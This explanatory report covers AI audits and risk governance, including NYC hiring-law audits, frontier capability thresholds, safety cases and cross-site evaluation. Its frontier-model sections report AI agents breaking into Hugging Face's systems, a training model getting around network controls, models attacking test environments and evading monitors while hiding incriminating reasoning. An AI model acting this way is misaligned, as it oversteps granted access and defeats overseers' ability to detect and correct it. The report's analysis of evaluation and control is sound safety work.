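| NIST's framework | Help organisations manage AI risk | Records of risks, measurements and decisions (voluntary) | The organisation | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certify how a company manages AI | Risk and impact assessments, monitoring, internal audits | Accredited auditor | Company chooses |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Advise on risk assessment | None | Nobody | None |
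| EU high-risk rules | Protect health, safety and fundamental rights | Tests, technical records, logs, monitoring after sale | Provider, or an outside body for many products | Provider chooses before testing |
| FDA device rules | Keep unsafe or ineffective devices off the market | Comparison with an existing device, or new clinical evidence | FDA, usually before sale | Usually specific to the product |
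| UL 4600 | Show that a driverless vehicle is acceptably safe | Safety case and indicators from use | Independent assessor | Developer chooses |
| New York City's hiring law | Reveal differences by sex and race | Yearly bias audit | Independent auditor and the city | None |

### Calculating an impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that rely mainly on software to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion. They must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software. The main result is the impact ratio:

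impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives an example in which software selects 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%). Dividing each rate by the higher one gives a ratio of 1 for men and 0.98 for women. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The city's law doesn't require employers to meet that threshold.

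The lowest ratio in the example is 0.79, for Native American women. The software selected 7 of the 17, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. To avoid drawing conclusions from so few people, the city lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided they publish the group's numbers and explain the omission. This is statistically sensible, but it can leave the smallest minorities without a ratio year after year.

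Some software scores applicants instead of selecting them. For these products, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. Filippi and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it misses differences elsewhere in the range of scores. For example, suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 510 men and 490 women score above the median. The published ratio of the women's rate to the men's would be 0.96. If the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, 70 men and 30 women, the ratio of interview rates would be 0.43.

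### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have decided that it influences their choices too little to qualify. Two employers could use the same product and reach different conclusions, depending on how much weight their recruiters give it. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law.

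Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits from 44 reports published up to November 2024, and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. The 53% is a share of audits rather than ratios, and one audit can contain many ratios. The city's example contains 23, and if each had a 9 in 386 chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of audits would include at least one. The later and larger sample could explain the rest of the gap.

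Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. The maximum penalty for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help applicants win a more expensive discrimination case. Wright and colleagues cite interviews in which auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer in their study had taken down a report with low ratios for two groups. If such withholding is common, the published audits make hiring software look fairer than it is.

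Missing data add more uncertainty. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by supposing that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If there are x of them, the group's selection rate must be between

selected / (applicants + x) and (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

The city's example leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. It gives Black applicants a ratio of 0.84, based on 170 selections from 390 applicants. If all 250 were Black, the ratio could be from 0.51 to 1.27, depending on how many were selected. If the unknown applicants instead have the same racial mix as the rest, about 38 of them are Black and the range is 0.77 to 0.94, which still includes values below 0.8. Across the audits with enough information for this calculation, Gerchick and colleagues found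 that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 under the first assumption and 28% under the second.

Some of the numbers had little connection with real hiring. About 16% of the audit reports used test data, which the law allows when an employer has too few real records. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Other audits pooled records from several employers, often without showing how many came from the employer that published the results. The formula can't produce a ratio above 1, but 54% of the audits reported at least one, usually because the auditor hadn't used the most selected group as the baseline.

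### What the city checked

New York's state comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but state auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% of the calls about hiring software never reached the responsible department.

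Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the city's reviews missed problems in published audits, but it doesn't show how many employers should have published an audit and didn't.

The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. This defence is weak because the city relied mainly on complaints, and few of the test complaints got through. Applicants may also not know that software rejected them. Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy sells these audits, report that the city accepted ten of the state's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

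The city may have become better at checking since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists who will help the department build cases. The city has had similar trouble tracking its own software. In August 2026, City & State (2026) reported that another state audit had criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report the AI they use.

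Nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, because researchers don't know how fair hiring software was before July 2023, and the employers that have published audits since then may not be typical. The law doesn't require an employer with a low ratio to do anything about it, as National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out. A state law signed in December 2025 puts more pressure on employers because it expressly allows claims based on discriminatory effects without proof of intent, but it also gives them another reason to keep bad results private.

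### Whether a process needs a pass mark

Defenders of frameworks without a pass mark argue that no single limit suits every use. A hospital might accept more false alarms from software that looks for cancer than from software that reorders bandages. A fair tool can also fail a fixed limit by chance. If an unbiased hiring tool gives every applicant a 50% chance of selection, the selection rate in a group of 17 applicants would still fall below 40%, or four-fifths of the expected rate, about 17% of the time. In a group of 100, it would do so about 2% of the time. A fair tool would therefore often fail an audit that covers many small groups.

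Critics reply that a company can complete every step and still accept any level of harm. New York's experience supports them, although the lack of a limit was only part of the problem. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the city left auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules don't specify whether an audit should cover the software alone or the whole hiring process. A pass mark of 0.8 would have helped little while employers could decide that the law didn't apply to them, or rely on other companies' data.

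Regulators can specify how to measure risk without deciding what result is acceptable. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes nine items that every audit report should contain, because regulators usually see only the report and not the code behind it. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to send their audits to a public archive and keep the old ones available. Both proposals would make results easier to compare without requiring agreement on how much inequality is too much.

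A limit can also trigger an investigation instead of an automatic ban, which is how federal agencies have used the four-fifths rule. Regulators could require employers to publish a margin of error, and could investigate only when the whole range lies below 0.8. They would then spend less time on groups of 17, but they would need another way to protect small groups, such as combining several years of data. For products with a narrow purpose, the FDA's practice of judging limits one product at a time seems better than a universal limit or no limit, though it requires a regulator with enough expert staff.

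Even a well-designed audit shows only part of the risk. Schwartz and Waters consider compliance checklists useful for documentation but argue that the checklists also need evidence about how a system behaves with real users. An impact ratio can't show whether the retailer's software picks people who are good at the job, or whether recruiters ignore its scores.

Some newer laws require less measurement than New York's. Connecticut's, which takes effect in October 2027, mainly requires employers to tell applicants and staff that they use such software, and draft rules in Illinois take a similar approach, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Both states also apply their discrimination laws to decisions made with AI, but an applicant who suspects bias will have no published selection rates to check.

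## Capability thresholds and safety cases for the most capable models

New York requires employers to publish selection rates but doesn't specify what they must do if a rate is bad. Developers of the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, have tried to connect measurements to decisions. They decide in advance which abilities would be dangerous without extra protection, test each new model for them, and promise to add safeguards or restrict the model if it has those abilities. A level of ability that triggers such a response is called a capability threshold.

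### From a severe harm to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harms and sets two thresholds for each. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, so it needs safeguards before release. Safeguards are also needed during development if a model reaches the Critical threshold, where it creates a new kind of danger.

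| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
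| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

Testers try to find the most that a determined attacker could get a model to do, a process they call elicitation. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the strongest settings and the best available tools. It still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because people keep finding ways to get a model to do more after its release.

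A developer can set its threshold below the level considered dangerous, to allow for better tools that raise a model's capabilities after release. Suppose experts consider a model dangerous once it can solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks, and better tools have added up to 15 tasks to earlier models' scores after release. The developer should act when a model solves 45. This will sometimes delay a harmless model, but if the developer waited until 60, it would release models that become dangerous a few months later.

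The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three kinds of test in *Frontier Capability Assessments*, its account of its members' practices. If a new model scores lower than one the developer has already judged safe, that comparison may be enough. Otherwise, testers look for a particular skill that experts consider an obstacle to an attack, such as laboratory technique. If the model seems to remove every obstacle, they can simulate much of the attack, for example in an uplift trial. Starting with the comparison saves effort, but if the developer wrongly judged the earlier model safe, it may repeat the mistake with every later model it compares to that one.

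OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the scores along with other evidence and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff write a second report on how severe harm could still happen and how well the safeguards work. The group then makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders make the final decision, with oversight from a board committee.

The safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI attaches no probability to that phrase. ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that a policy without a stated level of assurance isn't much of a commitment. The criticism is fair, because two executives could both follow the policy even if one accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance of thousands of deaths and the other refused it.

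### How GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

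OpenAI also had reason for caution because in July its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that did not involve Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training after the two events. It also describes new monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored activity.

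OpenAI assigned Astra the Critical level on 1 September and gave its evidence in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws in V8, a component of Google's Chrome browser, that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and also used two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

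A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of the two conditions in the table. OpenAI's summary of Astra's capabilities matches the first, which requires success against "many" critical systems, but the company gave details of only a few. The published evidence is therefore slightly weaker than that condition requires, though it is safer to treat a model as Critical too early than too late.

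OpenAI released Astra two days later, first offering its strongest hacking functions to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking requests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got past the model's own refusals, so preventing misuse depends heavily on other safeguards, such as monitoring and account checks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits the limits will also block some legitimate work on fixing security flaws.

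OpenAI did not follow its 2025 policy exactly. The policy's guideline for a Critical model was to halt development until the company had specified which safeguards would be sufficient, and the company expected to update the policy before any model reached that level. In August it paused only part of the work and promised a revision. Its announcements up to the release describe many safeguards but no general standard for the Critical level. OpenAI may have achieved the guideline's purpose, but outsiders have no written standard to check this against.

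In November, OpenAI gave the Critical rating to a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, and released it only to vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI says the model found 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity, and helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The model is meant to find and exploit flaws, so its safety depends mostly on who gets access, and a refusal rate does little to measure that.

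OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes these changes and confirms that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that in September a model in training got around the network controls, and that OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

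### When a rival doesn't stop

Anthropic's policy has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. OpenAI makes a similar division. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. A model can evidently be dangerous and still fall below a threshold, so the classification depends heavily on the threshold's exact wording and on who applies it.

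Anthropic once promised to pause development if it could not provide adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it rewrote its policy and dropped that promise for situations in which it has no significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI's policy allows it to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI announces the change, and that it remains more protective than the rival.

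Supporters of such exceptions argue that a pause by one company achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, and that pausing may let a less careful developer take the lead. Critics respond that competition is strongest when several companies approach a dangerous ability together, which is when a promise to stop would matter most. Part of the disagreement is factual, because a company that invokes the exception has to know what its rival's model can do and how well the rival's safeguards work, and it usually can't test either properly.

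InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal for common limits. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass an agreed level of ability. OpenAI would base the levels partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, and a lower perplexity means better prediction.

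Perplexity is easy to measure during training, but it measures prediction and is only indirectly connected to harm. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

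### Claims, arguments and evidence

A capability threshold shows when a model needs safeguards. To show that the safeguards are good enough, a developer can write a safety case, which makes a claim, argues for it, and gives evidence for each step. Makers of driverless cars do this under UL 4600. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training of the kind the company had paused. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability makes models harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

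OpenAI's tests of Astra can illustrate how a safety case works. After the Hugging Face incident, the company gave models very difficult hacking tasks, along with a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, took the bait in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. An invented safety case based on this result might be:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
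| Claim | Astra will not attack systems without permission when customers use it |
| Argument | A model willing to do so would take the bait in a test where cheating is tempting |
| Evidence | Astra never took the bait, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 56% of tests |

The evidence in this example supports a weaker claim than the safety case's main claim, which is the most common flaw in safety cases. It shows that Astra takes this kind of bait less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Even 100 independent tests without a failure would leave a failure rate of up to 3% plausible. Astra may also have recognised the tests, and customers will give it very different tasks. OpenAI cautions that the figures don't describe normal use. In simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be correct because the tests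 differ, but the second makes the broad claim hard to defend.

One weak step in a safety case can also undermine several others. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes four claims about OpenAI's models that the research group Apollo is assessing: training did not reward models for subverting human control, demanding tests do not provoke subversion, models have not attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If monitors could not detect that reasoning, the absence of known attempts is poor evidence that models made none during internal use.

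OpenAI has found reasons to doubt the last claim. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating reasoning, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed when testers told it to evade the monitors. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. It may have misbehaved half as often, or the monitors may have missed more of its misbehaviour. If they caught 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, the flags would halve without any change in behaviour. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues more generally that some of the apparent improvements may be warning signs.

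### Rules in Europe and the American states

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers can show most directly that they have done so by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which includes much of this process.

A developer that signs the code must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. For each, it must describe how the harm could occur, collect evidence from outside the model such as incident data, test the model, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. It then compares the result with risk levels it defined in advance, allows a safety margin, and decides whether to proceed. It must report all this to the European Commission and usually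 needs independent evaluators. The code goes further than a capability threshold because it requires an estimate of harm, although the developer still chooses what level is acceptable.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for these models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also impose fines up to the same maximum as for high-risk systems.

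California requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety policies, including how they set and test thresholds, and to report on their risk assessments when they release a new model. New York will have similar rules from January 2027, and Illinois adds an audit requirement. An audit that checks only whether a developer followed its own policy will be easy to pass if the policy is lenient.

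California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is much higher, starting at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI (2026) explains in a separate document how its practices fit the requirements of California and the EU, but it still manages the most serious risks under its own policy.

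### Government testers

British government researchers have tested frontier models since November 2023, and the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* was their first public analysis of trends. Developers provide access voluntarily. The institute publishes some results for models from different companies on the same tasks, a comparison outsiders can't make from each company's own thresholds. On its expert-level hacking tasks, for example, GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4%, compared with 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to Digital Watch. The institute cautions that such tests don't necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get a model to do.

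The American counterpart began as the AI Safety Institute and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their models before and after release (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Developers often give the centre versions with weakened safeguards or none, and it can test them in classified settings.

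By November the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Two former officials said staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead the centre to soften its findings, while others hope it will bring more money and influence.

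Some results still reach the public through partners. Scale, a company that builds AI tests, worked with CAISSI on a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the roughly 30 models Scale tested usually answered even when they identified a possible danger. This is useful evidence about safeguards in general, but it doesn't show whether a particular model has crossed its developer's threshold.

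The White House has been more secretive about its framework for testing the hacking abilities of frontier models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered the framework in June 2026, that officials completed it by early August, and that companies don't have to take part. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that officials did not disclose the document, the measurements or a starting date. The White House could reasonably keep the test questions secret and still publish what it measures and which results would concern officials.

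### Developers as their own examiners

The best argument for letting developers test their own models is that nobody else can do it as early or as quickly. OpenAI tested Astra during development and changed its plans within days. Apollo's assessment will take six people four months, and OpenAI may have a newer model by then.

The Michael Dukakis Institute credits OpenAI with disclosing facts about Astra that were against the company's interests, but objects that OpenAI both wrote the definition of Critical and graded the model, so outsiders can't tell how the rating compares with other companies' levels. Outside checks matter more when a developer concludes that a model has not crossed a threshold, as Anthropic did with CB-2, because that conclusion spares the developer from adding safeguards. Astra is less worrying because OpenAI reached the conclusion that was more burdensome for itself.

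In September 2026, six American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, a team to oversee them, outside assessments and an independent board committee to receive the findings, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* explains. None of this is binding. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the companies say only that they "believe" each company "should" take these steps.

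OpenAI has since given four outside groups access to some of its unreleased models, code, training data and staff. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run of its type. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. None of the four groups has been assigned to check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

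Apollo has negotiated fairly good terms for publishing its findings. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but can't object to a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI can also limit the evaluators' access or stop using them.

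Outsiders have tested particular abilities of Astra and investigated the Hugging Face incident, but the four groups have not yet reported on OpenAI's training and internal safeguards. California may learn more than any of them through its lawsuit against OpenAI, because a court can order the company to hand over records that invited evaluators have no right to see. The state's attorney general filed the suit in November, alleging that the incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control.

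## Which methods carry over from one setting to another

A clinic in Kenya that wants to offer a medical chatbot could reuse parts of the British trial of medical advice. The trial randomly assigned people to a chatbot or to their usual sources and compared their decisions, a procedure that should work in Kenya too. Its ten scenarios and answer key would need changes, because the best answer was sometimes to call an ambulance, and a patient far from a city may have none to call. The finding that chatbot users chose no better than the control group is the least likely to carry over, since Kenyan patients may have poorer alternatives than the British control group had.

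A procedure is a way of running a test, an instrument is a particular question set or judge, and a result is a score or rate. Evidence from hospitals, languages and roads suggests that procedures usually carry over to a new setting. Instruments often need changes, and a result can differ even between two hospitals in the same country.

### One sepsis model in many hospitals

In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of health-record software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it. Researchers often judge such a model by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

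Wong, Otles and co-authors published an independent test of the model in 2021. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, they found an AUC of 0.63, which was worse than earlier reports had suggested. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alarms were correct. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across independent tests. A hospital could therefore learn little from another hospital's AUC about how well the model would work on its own patients.

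In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can retrain on their own past patients. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had each retrained it.

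| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded because they began too early | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

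This time the AUC that Epic reported held up well at the four other sites, where the first version had scored only 0.65 to 0.84. Part of the newer version's advantage may come from how the study counted cases, because it used the same definition of sepsis that Epic had trained the model on, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains.

The alarm threshold did not carry over. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Nor does a high AUC guarantee that most alarms are correct. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer there. The share depends on how common sepsis is:

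share correct = 0.6v / [0.6v + f(1 − v)]

Here v is the share of visits with sepsis, and f is the share of patients without sepsis whom the model flags. At MetroHealth, v was 1.8% and f was 4%. If v had been 6.4%, as in Oregon, about half of the patients flagged at MetroHealth would have had sepsis.

Results also depend on which patients a study excludes. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the study left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. In Michigan, the model caught 60% of the remaining 70% of cases, or about 42% of the total. At Emory, the equivalent figure is 54%. Counting scores instead of patients can also change the result. In Oregon, 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis, but only 2% of the individual scores above the threshold came in the four hours before a patient developed it.

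Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at recognising sepsis present on arrival than sepsis that develops in hospital. At Emory, 71.5% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 38.9% in Michigan. The alarms were live during the study, so staff who ordered tests and antibiotics in response may have made the model look more accurate. The study also can't show how well the model works without retraining.

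The procedure itself carried over easily between sites. Each health system used the same definition of sepsis and the same 60% target, and analysed its own data without sharing patient records. Other hospitals could use the same procedure before they turn the alarm on. This would be especially worthwhile for the more than 100 organisations that still used the first version in August 2025.

### Safety tests in ten languages

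Government AI institutes test models together through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found three published joint exercises, the latest from July 2025. The American, British and Singaporean institutes began with a pilot in late 2024. According to NIST, they used benchmarks they knew were probably saturated, because the aim was to learn how to test together, not to produce new results.

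In February 2025, a larger group of institutes tested the safeguards of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, some of them from AILuminate (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Singapore ran the models, and an AI judge and human graders then assessed the answers.

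The two models gave acceptable answers 85.1% and 73.7% of the time on average, and every language came within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English. But on prompts that tried to get around the safeguards, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best-scoring language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

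The AI judge's reliability varied much more than a single accuracy figure would suggest:

| Language | Answers on which the judge and the human graders disagreed |
|---|---|
| English, Cantonese, Kiswahili and Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The judge disagreed with people more often in French than in Kiswahili, even though Kiswahili has less training text. Some of the variation may come from the graders, since different institutes graded different languages, often with only a few people. The prompts also differed. The Cantonese set left out attempts to get around safeguards, which caused the most disagreement in the other non-English languages that included them.

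The judge most often went wrong when an answer opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one example, a user with a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human grader rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to encourage the test.

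To correct the judge's score, a developer needs to know how often it misses unacceptable answers and how often it flags acceptable ones, in each language. The disagreement rate alone combines the two errors, which affect the score in opposite directions. Suppose people find 250 of 1,000 answers unacceptable, and the judge disagrees with them on 189. If all 189 are unacceptable answers that it missed, the judge will count only 61. If 95 are misses and 94 are false alarms, it will count 249, close to the correct total. Grading about 200 randomly chosen answers would be enough to estimate a disagreement rate of 15% to within 5 points, but estimating how often the judge misses unacceptable answers takes more, because only some of the 200 will be unacceptable.

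*IndicSafe* (2026) did a check of this kind for South Asian languages, comparing GPT-4o's judgements with those of 18 bilingual annotators on 3,000 answers. The average kappa was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two graders would agree on half the answers by chance, a kappa of 0.64 means they agree on 82%. The annotators' guidelines mirrored GPT-4o's instructions, which probably raised the agreement.

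A test question can also become invalid when it is moved to another language or country. Canada's institute found that machine translation into Cantonese kept slipping into Mandarin. One prompt in the copyright set involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian graders pointed out that his copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Helping someone copy the poem there would break no law, so the prompt no longer tested what its designers intended.

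*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes how the institutes applied these lessons in their July 2025 exercise on AI agents, using two judges and translating the judges' instructions. This is good evidence that institutes in different countries can share and improve a procedure, but weaker evidence that they would get the same results independently, because Singapore ran the main tests in both exercises. Only Japan and Australia repeated parts of the language tests on their own.

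### Driving in a new city

An insurer has to set a price when a driverless fleet enters a city where it has no record. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, starts from credibility theory, which insurers have long used to combine a small local record with a larger one:

estimate = Z × local rate + (1 − Z) × overall rate, where Z = w / (w + K)

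Here w is the local mileage, and K is the mileage at which the local record counts for half. K is larger when rates fluctuate more within each city and smaller when real differences between cities are greater. Jang applied the formula to 648 Waymo crashes, including minor ones, between June 2025 and April 2026. His results imply that K is about 56 million miles.

| City | Miles (millions) | Local crashes per million miles | Weight on local record | Estimate |
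|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

For Austin, Z is 7.3 / (7.3 + 56), or about 0.12. The estimate is therefore 6.12 crashes per million miles, much closer to the overall rate of 5.59 than to Austin's own 10.15. It may be too close to the overall rate. At 6.12, Waymo would have had about 45 crashes in Austin, but it had 74, which would be very unlikely if crashes were independent. However, Austin's own rate is also doubtful, because Jang divided recent mileage between the cities according to their shares of all Waymo's driving to the end of 2025. Waymo started later in Austin, so the city's share of recent miles was probably larger than Jang assumed, and its crash rate lower.

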